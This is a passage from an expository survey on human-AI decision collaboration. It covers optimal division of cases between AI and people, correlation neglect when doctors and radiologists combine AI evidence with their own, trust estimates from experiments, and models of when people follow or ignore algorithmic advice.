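Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out how to make this division and tested it on fact-checking. Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and suppose that these estimates are accurate on average. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. The best policy automates the case if

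V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and otherwise gives it to the person. The designer doesn't need to know what people know, how hard they work or what mistakes they make in reasoning, because V already includes the effect of all these. Economists call a quantity like this a sufficient statistic.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements from a database built on Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. It had no internet access but the participants did, so they could get side information from a quick search. When the AI gave a statement a 0.5 probability of being true, participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, participants would have been right more often by accepting its answer. They also judged their own certainty poorly, since 29% of the statements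 they rated as definitely false were true.

The second stage, that September, tested five policies on new participants.

| Who decides | What the person sees from the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI, always | – | 73.3% |
| person, always | nothing | 68.9% |
| person, always | its estimate | 72.3% |
| person, always | one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI if confident, otherwise person | nothing | 74.7% |
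| AI if confident, otherwise person | its estimate | 74.9% |

The first premise holds here too, since people who saw the AI's estimate and could depart from it were slightly less accurate than the AI alone. But banning all departures was not the best policy. Dividing the cases between the AI and people who saw its estimate was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than leaving every case to the AI, and 2.6 points more accurate than leaving every case to people with the AI's help. This is nearly all the gain that was possible. A formula that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to combine the AI's estimates with the participants' own reached 75.3% accuracy.

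Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people. Showing people the AI's estimate in the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The gain was small because people did about equally well whatever estimate they saw in the uncertain range. They also looked less hard for side information when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when it was certain than when its estimate was 0.5. Even so, they departed from confident estimates too often, mainly because they trusted their own information too much, whereas the explanation given for this in an earlier experiment with radiologists was too little trust in the AI.

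The method works only if the model is more reliable in some cases than in others and its output shows which cases those are. The full model in the running example is off by 0.5 for every patient, so grouping patients by their score would achieve nothing.

It also assumes that V(x) is the same however the AI arrives at x and whatever the policy for showing it. This holds for an ideal reasoner, and for some less than ideal ones, if the person's information and the AI's are independent given the truth. It usually fails if the two are linked other than through the truth. For example, suppose the person always has exactly the same information as the AI. If the AI's probability is 0.5, the person is right half the time. If it is 0 or 1, but the person is shown only that the two are equally likely, the average is still 0.5, but the person is always right.

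In the experiment the two sources were only weakly correlated, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The first stage predicted an accuracy of 67.3% for people without help, but the actual figure was 68.9%, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people. The predictions for the policies that divided the cases were within 0.2 points. A hospital could not count on this, because delay, race and income overlap heavily. It would have to test the division of cases on its own doctors before relying on it.

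The best division also changes as models improve. In the August 2026 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, using the V they had already measured. The best policy would still give people a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements, but it would be negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

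## Always using side information and counting evidence twice

A doctor who follows the always rule adds the whole of the delay to the score for every patient, whatever the model has already used:

h = f(x) + s.

Amin and colleagues describe how a careful physician could count the same evidence twice. An AI's recommendation may already account for certain test results, and a physician who doesn't realise this may adjust for them again.

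### How the more accurate score does worse

In the running example, one patient has a full-model score of 3.5, a delay of 3 and a true risk of 4. If the doctor adds the delay to that score, the estimate is 6.5, although no patient can have a risk above 5. The reduced model, with its constant set to 0, gives this patient a score of 1, and adding the delay gives the true risk of 4.

Under the always rule, a doctor with the full model's score overestimates every patient's risk by r + i + 0.5. The overestimate is 0.5 for a quarter of patients, 1.5 for half and 2.5 for the remaining quarter, so the mean squared error is 2.75, more than twice the 1.25 from guessing a risk of 2.5 for every patient.

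| Score | Error if the doctor follows the score | Error if the doctor adds the delay |
|---|---|---|
| full model | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| reduced model, constant 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| reduced model, constant 0 | 3 | 0 |

Ranking the scores from best to worst for a doctor who adds nothing gives the exact reverse of the ranking for a doctor who adds everything. The two errors in each row add up to 3, the average of s². When the doctor adds s to a score that already includes the expected delay, E[s | x], the final judgement is too high by exactly E[s | x]. The better the model is at guessing the delay, the more its guess varies from patient to patient. This lowers the model's own error and raises the doctor's by the same amount, so their sum stays the same.

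Most of the 2.75 comes from a constant overestimate of 1.5, which a doctor might notice and subtract. The error would then be 0.5, the same as for the doctor who corrected the full model's score for the average delay.

A more accurate model can therefore make the combined system worse, but only if the extra accuracy comes from inferring what the human will add anyway. If the reduced model had left out diabetes, restoring it would help a doctor who follows the always rule as much as one who follows the never rule.

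### A model of overlapping evidence

In the running example, the doctor knows the delay exactly and the parts of the risk add up. Usually, though, both the human and the model have uncertain evidence about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a disease. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this more general case in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*.

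A log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one possibility over another. Suppose a symptom is four times as likely in people with a disease as in people without it. The likelihood ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.39. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, seeing the symptom should raise the chance of disease to 80%. Log-likelihood ratios can be added when the pieces of evidence are independent. But if a doctor and an AI have both noticed the same symptom, and the doctor adds the AI's 1.39 to their own, the odds become 16 to 1 and the chance of disease 94%, although the doctor has learned nothing new. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, because the person treats two overlapping sources as if they were independent.

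In the model of Kong and colleagues, the evidence about a question consists of many small cues, each equally informative on average. The human has some of them and the AI has others, and ℓ_H and ℓ_A are the totals of their log-likelihood ratios. Five quantities then describe the situation:

- **Human capability, τ_H,** is proportional to the number of cues the human has.
- **AI capability, τ_A,** is the same for the AI.
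- **Overlap, λ,** is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has.
- **Awareness, α,** is how much of the overlap the human allows for, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.
- **Trust, β,** multiplies the weight the human gives the AI's evidence. At 1 there is no discount, and below 1 the human trusts the AI too little.

Either party alone answers correctly with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where τ is that party's capability and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A capability of 1 gives an accuracy of 76%, and a capability of 2 gives 84%.

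The human combines the evidence as w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A and answers yes if the total is above zero. The weights are

w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

w_A = β · τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A).

When α and β are both 1, these are the benchmark decision-maker's weights. When α is 0, the overlap drops out of the formulas, so w_H is 1 and w_A is β. A person with no awareness (α = 0) and full trust (β = 1) therefore adds ℓ_H and ℓ_A, which is the always rule for this kind of problem.

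The accuracy of the combined system is Φ(r), where

r = (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √(2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A λ τ_A)).

The numerator measures how strongly the evidence points to the right answer on average, and the denominator measures how much the evidence varies by chance. The last term under the root is there because the shared cues enter both totals, so a misleading shared cue pushes both toward the wrong answer.

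A bigger AI's information won't necessarily overlap less with the human's. Kong and colleagues show that if an AI improves by picking up more cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected overlap stays equal to the share of the pool that the human has. The overlap could be different for an AI with different training data, or one built to find cues that people miss.

### When the AI helps, harms or does better alone

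For a person with no awareness of overlap, Kong and colleagues find two thresholds for the AI's capability. The person does better with the AI than without it if τ_A is above

τ_aug = τ_H · (β + 2λ − 2) / β,

and the AI does better alone than with the person if τ_A is above

τ_auto = τ_H · (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ).

These thresholds divide a chart of AI capability against overlap into three regions. In the impairment region, below the lower threshold, the person alone is most accurate. In the complementarity region, between the thresholds, the person and the AI together are most accurate. In the automation region, above the upper threshold, the AI alone is most accurate. If the overlap is no more than 1 − β/2, the lower threshold is zero or negative, and even a weak AI helps. As the overlap grows beyond that, the complementarity region narrows from both sides, and at complete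 overlap it disappears except for a tie at τ_A = τ_H.

With an overlap of 0.9 and full trust, the lower threshold is 0.8 times the human's capability and the upper one is about 1.07 times. Suppose the human's capability is 1 and the AI's is 0.5. The human alone is right 76.0% of the time and the AI alone 69.1%. When the human adds the two totals, the pair is right 75.3% of the time. The benchmark decision-maker would weight the human's evidence by 0.92 and the AI's by 0.17, and would be right 76.1% of the time.

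The loss here is small and would stay small with a weaker or stronger AI. With human capability at 1, full trust and an overlap of 0.9, the AI lowers the human's accuracy by at most about 0.9 percentage points, and with complete overlap by at most 1.3 points. The chart of regions shows who does best but not by how much, so a large region of impairment need not mean large losses.

Double counting can do more harm when someone must state a probability or estimate a quantity than when they only answer yes or no, because it also makes them overconfident. If the human and the AI are equally capable and the overlap is 0.9, a person who adds the two totals gives the same yes-or-no answers as the benchmark decision-maker, but their log-odds are 1.9 times as large as they should be.

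The same six researchers had worked out a version for estimating a quantity in February 2026, in the paper by Amin and colleagues. It used squared error and assumed full trust and no awareness. Let τ_0 be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, and let T be the sum of τ_0, τ_H and τ_A. The expected loss is then

1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The first term is the loss if the two sources really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. If τ_0 and τ_H are both 1, τ_A is 0.5 and the overlap is 0.9, the AI raises the person's loss from 0.5 to 0.544. At these values of τ_0 and τ_H, complementarity is impossible at any overlap above 0.75, whereas in the November model it remains possible up to complete overlap. In the February model, people who double count also give too little weight to what they knew beforehand. The November model starts from even odds, so people have no earlier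 knowledge to neglect. When one answer is more likely than the other from the start, the November paper also finds that complementarity ends before the overlap is complete.

Both versions imply that an improving AI will eventually do better alone than with a person who neglects any overlap, however small. The person's mistake causes this, since the benchmark decision-maker is never less accurate than the AI.

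### Why too little trust can protect

Persuading a person who undervalues an AI to trust it more can make matters worse if they also count evidence twice. The table gives the thresholds for a person with no awareness and expresses capabilities as multiples of the human's.

| Trust β | Overlap above which a weak AI does harm | AI helps above, if overlap is 0.9 | AI is better alone above, if overlap is 0.9 |
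|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.08 |

When a person trusts the AI less, the region where the AI does harm shrinks, because the person gives less weight to evidence they have already counted. But the point at which the AI would do better alone also comes earlier, because the person makes less use of any new information it provides.

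This works because a yes-or-no answer depends only on whether the weighted total is above zero, so only the ratio between the two weights matters. In the numerical case above, the benchmark weights were 0.17 for the AI and 0.92 for the human, a ratio of 0.18. A person who discounts the AI's evidence to 0.18 of its face value will answer every question as the benchmark decision-maker would, even if they have never thought about overlap. This person does better with the AI than without it at any level of trust below 0.4.

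For a person with no awareness, the trust that exactly cancels the double counting is

β = τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − λτ_A).

This is below 1 if the AI is less capable than the human, 1 if they are equally capable, and above 1 if the AI is more capable. Trusting the AI too little therefore protects people only when it is less capable than they are. When the AI is more capable, a person who double counts should trust it more than its evidence seems to deserve, because their own evidence mostly repeats part of the AI's.

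### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for both mistakes in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past cases from Stanford's healthcare system. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It was side information because the AI, a 2019 academic model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray.

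The researchers used three designs. In the largest, 159 radiologists read 15 patients under each of the four conditions and never saw a patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings matter most here because they show what a radiologist believed about a patient before and after seeing the AI's prediction.

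For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of several conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. Accuracy therefore means agreement with these specialists, though the main results held under several other definitions of the correct answer.

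The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a formula that combined its predictions with a radiologist's would have beaten 86% of them. Seeing a patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their answers about 18% of the way towards the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain.

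To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation for the radiologists' beliefs:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b · (the AI's evidence) + d · (log-odds before seeing it).

The AI's evidence is again a log-likelihood ratio. An ideal radiologist has b and d both equal to 1 and works out what the AI's prediction adds to their own reading of the X-ray. A radiologist who neglects the overlap works out what the prediction would mean to someone who hadn't seen the X-ray.

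The version with neglect fitted the data much better than either version without it. With neglect included, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved and kept nearly all the weight on their own opinion.

Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who made only that mistake would still gain something by moving in the right direction, though not far enough. Neglecting the overlap can move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition and the AI gives a particular patient a probability of 30%. A radiologist who compares this with the average patient's 10% will raise their estimate. But if the AI usually gives 50% for X-rays that look this bad to the radiologist, they should lower it. The doctor in the running example makes the same error by raising the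 score for a delay that is longer than average but shorter than the delay already reflected in the model's score.

The radiologists' answers fit this explanation. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, while an ideal radiologist would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the readings by how neglect would affect each one. The effects below are changes in the distance between the radiologist's probability and the correct answer (0 or 1).

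| Effect of neglecting the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

These changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares, which is how radiologists could respond to a good AI without becoming more accurate.

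This is good evidence that the radiologists did not allow properly for the overlap, because the harm appears in the raw comparisons as well as in the fitted equation. The evidence that they ignored it completely is weaker. The researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis, and they mainly compared complete neglect with full allowance, so radiologists who allowed for a small part of the overlap might look much like those who ignored it. The equation also describes the group as a whole, and about 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI.

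Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should handle each case, given how these radiologists behaved. For cloudy areas in the lungs, if a missed diagnosis is serious enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. If they combined the prediction with their own information correctly, they should see it in most of the cases they are given. A single task therefore contains cases of both what Kong and colleagues call automation and what they call impairment, depending on how certain the AI is.

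### Crowd workers and chatbots

Kong and colleagues tested their own model on ChatBench, a dataset that Serina Chang and colleagues published in 2025. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the part that Kong and colleagues used, each worker first answered alone and said how confident they were, then talked to a chatbot and gave a final answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, assigned at random. Dropping conversations in which the chatbot never gave a definite answer left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

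The workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with a chatbot. With GPT-4o they reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, which puts it in the region of automation. With Llama they reached 79.5%, too close to tell apart from the 78.7% that Llama reached alone. The workers seem to have treated the two chatbots alike, and about 93% of the difference in their gains came from the difference in the chatbots' accuracy.

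Kong and colleagues estimate the workers' trust at 0.285, which means the workers gave the chatbot's evidence just over a quarter of its proper weight. When a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the worker's final answer matched GPT-4o's about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that picked the answer more likely to be right followed GPT-4o 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The same rule did slightly worse than the workers who used Llama, because it relied on a coarser summary of the evidence than they had.

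The trust estimate depends on how the researchers measured the chatbot's evidence. They used its success rate over up to 50 attempts at the same question, but a worker saw only one conversation and couldn't know that rate. For about 62% of the answer pairs, the chatbot had been right every time or wrong every time, which implies infinitely strong evidence, so the researchers had to cap it. The trust estimate ranged from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on the cap. The workers used the chatbots less than someone who knew these success rates would have, but some of the shortfall may be reasonable caution.

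The overlap was small, at 0.071 for GPT-4o and 0.127 for Llama. By subject, it was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. People and chatbots probably follow similar steps in mathematics. Another method, which inferred the overlap from the workers' behaviour, gave 0.478 for GPT-4o and 0.365 for Llama. These figures are hard to believe. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o's capability in that calculation was about five times the workers', so the overlap could be only about 0.2 even if GPT-4o shared every cue the workers had.

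The two methods' estimates of awareness differ even more: one is 0.315 and the other is 1, the highest value the model allows. Kong and colleagues conclude that their data can't determine awareness but do rule out strict neglect, meaning an awareness of exactly zero. Fixing awareness at zero made the sum of squared errors in their equations 141 times larger. They also point out that the estimated overlap was above zero in every resampling of the data, but this shows only that there was overlap people could neglect.

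The poor fit is better evidence, though it has another possible explanation. In this model, a person unaware of the overlap must give their own evidence a weight of exactly 1. If the workers discounted their first answers for another reason, such as knowing they were bad at physics, the discount would show up in the model as awareness of the overlap. The equation for the radiologists avoids this problem because it estimates the weight on their own opinion separately.

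### Where the experiments agree and clash

The two studies found similar levels of trust in the AI. Radiologists gave it a weight of 0.26 and online workers gave it 0.285, although the radiologists saw explicit probabilities and the workers had a conversation. The studies measured the AI's evidence differently, so the match may be partly luck, but both groups clearly relied too little on a system that was better than most of them. Neither group followed the always rule exactly, which would require full weight on the model's output. The radiologists came close to following the other half of the rule, because they kept almost full weight on their own information and added the AI's evidence as if it were independent.

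The studies differ on how much assistance helped and on whether people neglect overlap in the evidence. The chatbots raised accuracy by 21 points, while the radiology AI produced no average gain. Much of this difference probably comes from the people and the tasks. The workers were wrong on almost four questions in ten, and the chatbots could supply a lot of information the workers lacked. The radiologists were experts, and the AI used only an X-ray that they were also looking at.

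The same difference in overlap may explain the disagreement about neglect. If only 7% of the AI's evidence is already familiar, a person who allows for the overlap and one who ignores it will give almost the same answers, so ChatBench is poorly suited to distinguishing them. Neglect could also do little harm there, since at a trust of 0.285 the model of Kong and colleagues predicts impairment only if the overlap is above about 0.86. The radiology result fits complete neglect better than full allowance, and the ChatBench result excludes only complete neglect. Both results would be consistent with people noticing only a little of the overlap.

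A stronger test would give the same people two AI systems of similar accuracy, one that overlaps heavily with what they know and one that hardly overlaps with it. People who allow for overlap should give the first system less weight, while people who neglect it should weight both equally. Kong and colleagues base their method on this contrast, but their two chatbots' overlaps differed by less than 0.06. They suggest applying the method to radiologists reading X-rays, where the overlap is probably much larger.

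## Using side information in some cases only

Under a state-dependent rule, the weight g in h = f(x) + g·s varies from patient to patient, so a doctor adds the delay for only some patients, or adds more of it for some than for others.

The benchmark decision-maker also follows a rule of this kind. With the full model in the running example, the correct adjustment is always +0.5 or −0.5. For a patient with a delay of 3 and an expected delay of 2.5, g would have to be 1/6. If the delay was 2 instead, g would have to be −1/4 to lower the score. For a patient who came immediately, no value of g works, because the score is 0.5 too high and g times zero is zero.

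Nobody is likely to vary g this finely. The formal models describe cruder switches, which differ mainly in what turns them on or off: the model's weights, how confident the person and the model are, what the model recommends, the effort of looking for more information, or how the decision will look to an employer.

### The weights inside the model

The simulated doctors of Hilgard and colleagues react to the model's coefficients, which are the points it gives for each feature. If the model puts a lot of weight on race or income, they suspect that the score already includes the delay, and they add less of it:

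h = f(x) + σ(1/w − 2)·s.

Here w is the larger of the coefficients on race and income, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula replaces any w below 0.0001 with 0.0001.

| Larger coefficient, w | Weight on the delay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 |
| close to 0 | close to 1 |

A switch like this can suit two very different models. If it turned off completely for the full model and on completely for the reduced model with its constant at 0, the doctor's errors would be 0.25 and 0, respectively. The never rule and the always rule each do badly with one of these models.

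Under the published formula, the doctor still adds 27% of the delay when using the full model (w = 1). This gives an error of 0.33, slightly worse than ignoring the delay. However, the paper's main text describes the weight as a probability. If 27% of doctors add the whole delay and the rest add nothing, the average error is 0.92, because errors are squared.

The formula does well with a model between the two extremes. Suppose a score gives half a point each for race and income and has a constant of 0.25. Using the formula, the doctor adds half the delay and has an error of 0.06, compared with 0.94 from ignoring the delay and 0.69 from adding all of it.

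This kind of dependence helps when the coefficients show how much of the delay the score already contains, but they don't always. The doctor reduces the adjustment as much for a model that uses only race as for one that uses race and income, although the first model's score contains less of the delay. A proxy that the doctor doesn't recognise doesn't affect the switch. The constant doesn't affect it either, so the reduced model with its constant at 1.5 leads to the same error of 2.25 as under the always rule. Even a perfect switch only prevents double counting. With the full model, the doctor still leaves out the unexpected part of the delay, which the benchmark decision-maker would add.

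The paper's main text states the rule using the model's coefficients, as above, but the formula in the appendix uses the patient's own values for race and income instead. Taken literally, the appendix formula describes a doctor who, whatever the model does, adds 27% of the delay for any patient who has a low income or belongs to the late-arriving group, and the full delay for everyone else.

With the full model, this doctor has an error of 0.36, close to the 0.33 under the first reading. With the reduced model and a constant of 0, the error is 1.54 instead of 0, because the doctor discounts the delay for three in four patients even though the score doesn't include any of it. A doctor who reacts only to the patient can't benefit when a designer removes the proxies.

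The appendix formula is probably a mistake. According to the sentence that introduces it, doctors use the delay less as the model puts more weight on the two features. Hilgard and colleagues also trained a small neural network to imitate the doctors, and the part that sets how much side information is used takes the coefficients as input.

### How sure the person and the model are

Those doctors start from the score and decide whether to add what they know. People can also start from their own judgement, which already includes their side information, and decide whether to change it in light of the model's output. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) developed a model of this process in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, using experiments with more than 1,100 online workers. The workers answered questions such as which of two periods a painting came from, or whether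 a forum post was sarcastic. They moved a pointer along a scale from certain of one answer to certain of the other, saw advice on the same scale, and could then move the pointer again.

Depending on the task and on whether the advice carried a human or an AI label, they moved it in only 34% to 55% of cases. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore divide the response into two stages. In the activation stage, a person decides whether to respond to the advice at all. In the integration stage, they decide how far to move. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, write this as an equation. If r₁ is the first judgement and a is the advice, the final judgement is

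- r₁, with probability 1 − p(r₁, a);
- u(r₁, a), with probability p(r₁, a).

The function u gives the revised judgement of someone who responds. The rule is state-dependent because the probability p depends on the case. A person who doesn't respond relies entirely on their own information, which is the reverse of the never rule.

The first paper estimated what affects p, the chance that a worker responds to advice. For a worker with an even chance of responding, a one-standard-deviation rise in their own confidence lowers the chance to 36%, while the same rise in the advice's confidence raises it to 55%. If the advice agrees with the worker's first answer, the chance falls to 17%, partly because someone who is already almost certain has no room to move the pointer further. Labelling the same advice as coming from an AI or from people changed how often workers responded, but did not significantly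 change how far they moved the pointer when they responded.

A test with 37 dermatologists, who decided from photographs whether to take a biopsy, found similar effects of confidence and agreement. The more experienced dermatologists were less likely to respond to the AI's advice. These results don't show how people treat side information in the strict sense, because the dermatologists saw the same photographs as the AI, and the online workers were given the average answer of earlier participants who had looked at the same items.

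It is easier to see when this dependence works in a simplified version from the second paper, where people either keep their own answer or adopt the advice exactly. They adopt it if

confidence of the advice > own confidence + ε.

A positive ε means they favour their own answer. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 50%, and a doctor is 70% sure that a patient doesn't have it. An AI with independent evidence is 75% sure that the patient does. The doctor's odds are 7 to 3 against disease and the AI's are 3 to 1 for it, which together give a 56% chance of disease. With ε at 0, the doctor adopts the AI's answer, as the benchmark decision-maker would. With ε at 0.1, the doctor keeps the original answer and is right 44% of the time in such cases.

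When ε is 0, this rule always gives the same yes-or-no answer as the benchmark, provided that the two sources are independent, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and both confidence levels are accurate, because the more confident source then has the stronger evidence. The rule still gives the wrong probability, since the doctor would now adopt the AI's answer and say 75% instead of 56%.

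However, people often misjudge how likely they are to be right. One example in the second paper assumes that a person who is 80% confident in an answer is right only 64% of the time. That person would reject contrary advice with an accurate confidence of 70%, even though the advice is more likely to be right.

When Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou fitted their equation to data from four tasks, it predicted that people would respond most often to advice that was confidently wrong. Most people's first answers were right, so confident wrong advice usually contradicted them, and disagreement makes people respond. Some people who responded only became less sure and kept their answer. But people who respond to confident disagreement depend heavily on the AI being confident only when it is right.

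### What the model recommends

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, consider an algorithm that recommends yes, recommends no or makes no recommendation. They borrow the idea of potential outcomes from the study of cause and effect, where researchers compare what would happen to the same person with and without a treatment. McLaughlin and Spiess compare the decisions a person would make about the same case in each of the three situations. These decisions can combine in eight ways, which fall into four types.

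| Type | Decision after "no" | Decision after silence | Decision after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignore | own | own | own |
| comply | no | own | yes |
| defy | yes | own | no |
| change | opposite of own | own | opposite of own |

These types describe responses to particular cases, so the same doctor may comply for one patient and ignore the algorithm for the next. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation can only move people towards what it recommends, which rules out the last two types. They accept that defiance could make sense if the algorithm were bad enough. The final decision D then depends on the recommendation R, on whether the person complies (C = 1) or ignores it (C = 0), and on A, the decision the person makes without guidance:

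- D = R, if there is a recommendation and C = 1;
- D = A, otherwise.

A person follows the never rule if C = 1 in every case, and a state-dependent rule if C varies with what the person knows about the case.

A recommendation that is usually wrong can still be useful if people follow it only in some cases. Suppose that, without the algorithm, a doctor would send home 100 patients with identical records, 40 of whom need to stay. The algorithm can't tell them apart, so it recommends admitting them all, which is wrong for 60 of them.

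| Whom the doctor admits | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| nobody | 40 |
| all 100 | 60 |
| 50 chosen at random | 50 |
| 30 of the 40 who need it and 20 of the other 60 | 30 |

The doctor complies equally often in the last two rows, but only the last row improves on having no algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess measure this selectivity by κ, which is how often people comply when their own decision would have been wrong, divided by how often they comply when it would have been right. In the last row these rates are 75% and 33%, so κ is 2.25. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the recommendation helps when κ is above 1.5, the ratio of the 60 correct decisions to the 40 wrong ones. A doctor can reach a κ that high by complying mainly when unsure, as long as the doctor tends to be unsure about the patients they would otherwise get wrong.

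McLaughlin and Spiess tested whether people follow an algorithm selectively in an online experiment with 1,083 participants, who each decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. A sensible participant would therefore hire every engineering applicant, whatever the algorithm recommended, and use its recommendations for the rest.

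Participants mostly did this, though not consistently. With an algorithm designed to be as accurate as possible by itself, they made the right decision 76.2% of the time, about the same as the 76% the algorithm would have achieved alone. Another algorithm gave the best advice for sales and communications applicants and ignored engineers, on the assumption that participants would overrule its advice on engineers. Participants who used it were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those without an algorithm.

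The experiment made it unusually easy to tell when to ignore the algorithm. A doctor has no chart of how delay combines with the features in a risk score, but participants had a chart of how role and personality determined an applicant's quality, and they had to pass a quiz on it before starting. Even so, 376 of the 961 participants who received recommendations got at least one question about their own algorithm wrong, and among those 376 the differences between algorithms were mostly not significant.

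Compliance can also change with the algorithm. People may respond differently to a recommendation to hire if the algorithm recommends everyone than if it recommends only a few applicants. If they know when the algorithm makes no recommendation, they may also infer something from not getting one. So a hospital that measures how selectively its doctors comply with one system can't assume that they will treat its replacement in the same way.

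### The effort of finding out

In the cases so far, the person already had the side information. Often they must spend time getting it, and the model's output affects whether doing so seems worthwhile. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) studies this using rational inattention, a theory in which people decide how closely to look by weighing the benefit of a better decision against the mental effort.

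Suppose a doctor must decide whether a patient has an urgent condition. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Let μ be the probability of the condition before the doctor looks further, and let λ be the cost of attention, which is higher for someone tired or busy. The effort is λ times the amount of uncertainty that looking removes. It pays to look only if

1/(e^(1/λ) + 1) < μ < e^(1/λ)/(e^(1/λ) + 1).

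Outside this range, the doctor picks the more likely answer. Inside it, the doctor looks just hard enough to be right with a probability equal to the upper limit.

A machine now checks part of the evidence without any effort from the doctor. It either rules the condition out with certainty or flags the patient, which raises the probability of the condition. The following figures come from putting illustrative numbers into the formulas of Boyacı and colleagues. The cost of attention is 0.91, so the doctor looks further only when the probability is between 25% and 75%.

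| Patients with the condition | Machine | Correct | Missed | False alarms | Doctor looks further at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 80% | 20% | 0% | nobody |
| 20% | flags 40% of patients, half of whom have it | 90% | 5% | 5% | flagged patients |
| 40% | none | 75% | 17.5% | 7.5% | everybody |
| 40% | flags 50% of patients, four-fifths of whom have it | 90% | 0% | 10% | nobody |

When 20% of patients have the condition, a doctor who gets the machine starts looking for side information about flagged patients, because they are uncertain enough to be worth the effort. When 40% have it, a flag leaves too little doubt to justify looking further, and a doctor who used to examine everybody now accepts the machine's answer for everybody. The participants in the fact-checking experiment behaved somewhat like this when they spent less time on statements about which the AI was certain.

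Accuracy rises in both cases, and Boyacı and colleagues prove that in their model the machine can never lower it. False alarms also rise in both, which matters if they do serious harm. The proof assumes that the machine's partial information is correct and that the doctor combines it perfectly with anything else they find, so it doesn't cover a doctor who counts the same evidence twice.

In this model, someone who could look without effort would always be right. The machine brings the doctor closer to that accuracy, but when it leads the doctor to stop looking, it also leaves the remaining 10% of errors uncorrected. Stopping is still the doctor's best choice once effort is taken into account. A hospital that cares more about errors than about its doctors' effort would want them to keep looking.

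A machine's input can also increase people's workload. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where Boyacı and de Véricourt work, said in a press release that machine input adds most to people's mental workload when they are under time pressure or doing several things at once. The example with 20% of patients shows why. The busy doctor makes no effort without the machine, but looks at 40% of patients with it. If the cost of attention were half as high, the doctor would look at every patient even without the machine, and using it would reduce total effort by about 16%.

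### Looking able

The last switch depends on the worker's reputation, not on the quality of the decision. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who forecasts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur and wants to impress the manager. The worker sees an algorithm's forecast and also has a private signal, which is the side information. This signal is more accurate than the algorithm for high-skill workers and less accurate for low-skill workers. Workers know their own skill, but the manager doesn't. The manager sees both forecasts and eventually the outcome.

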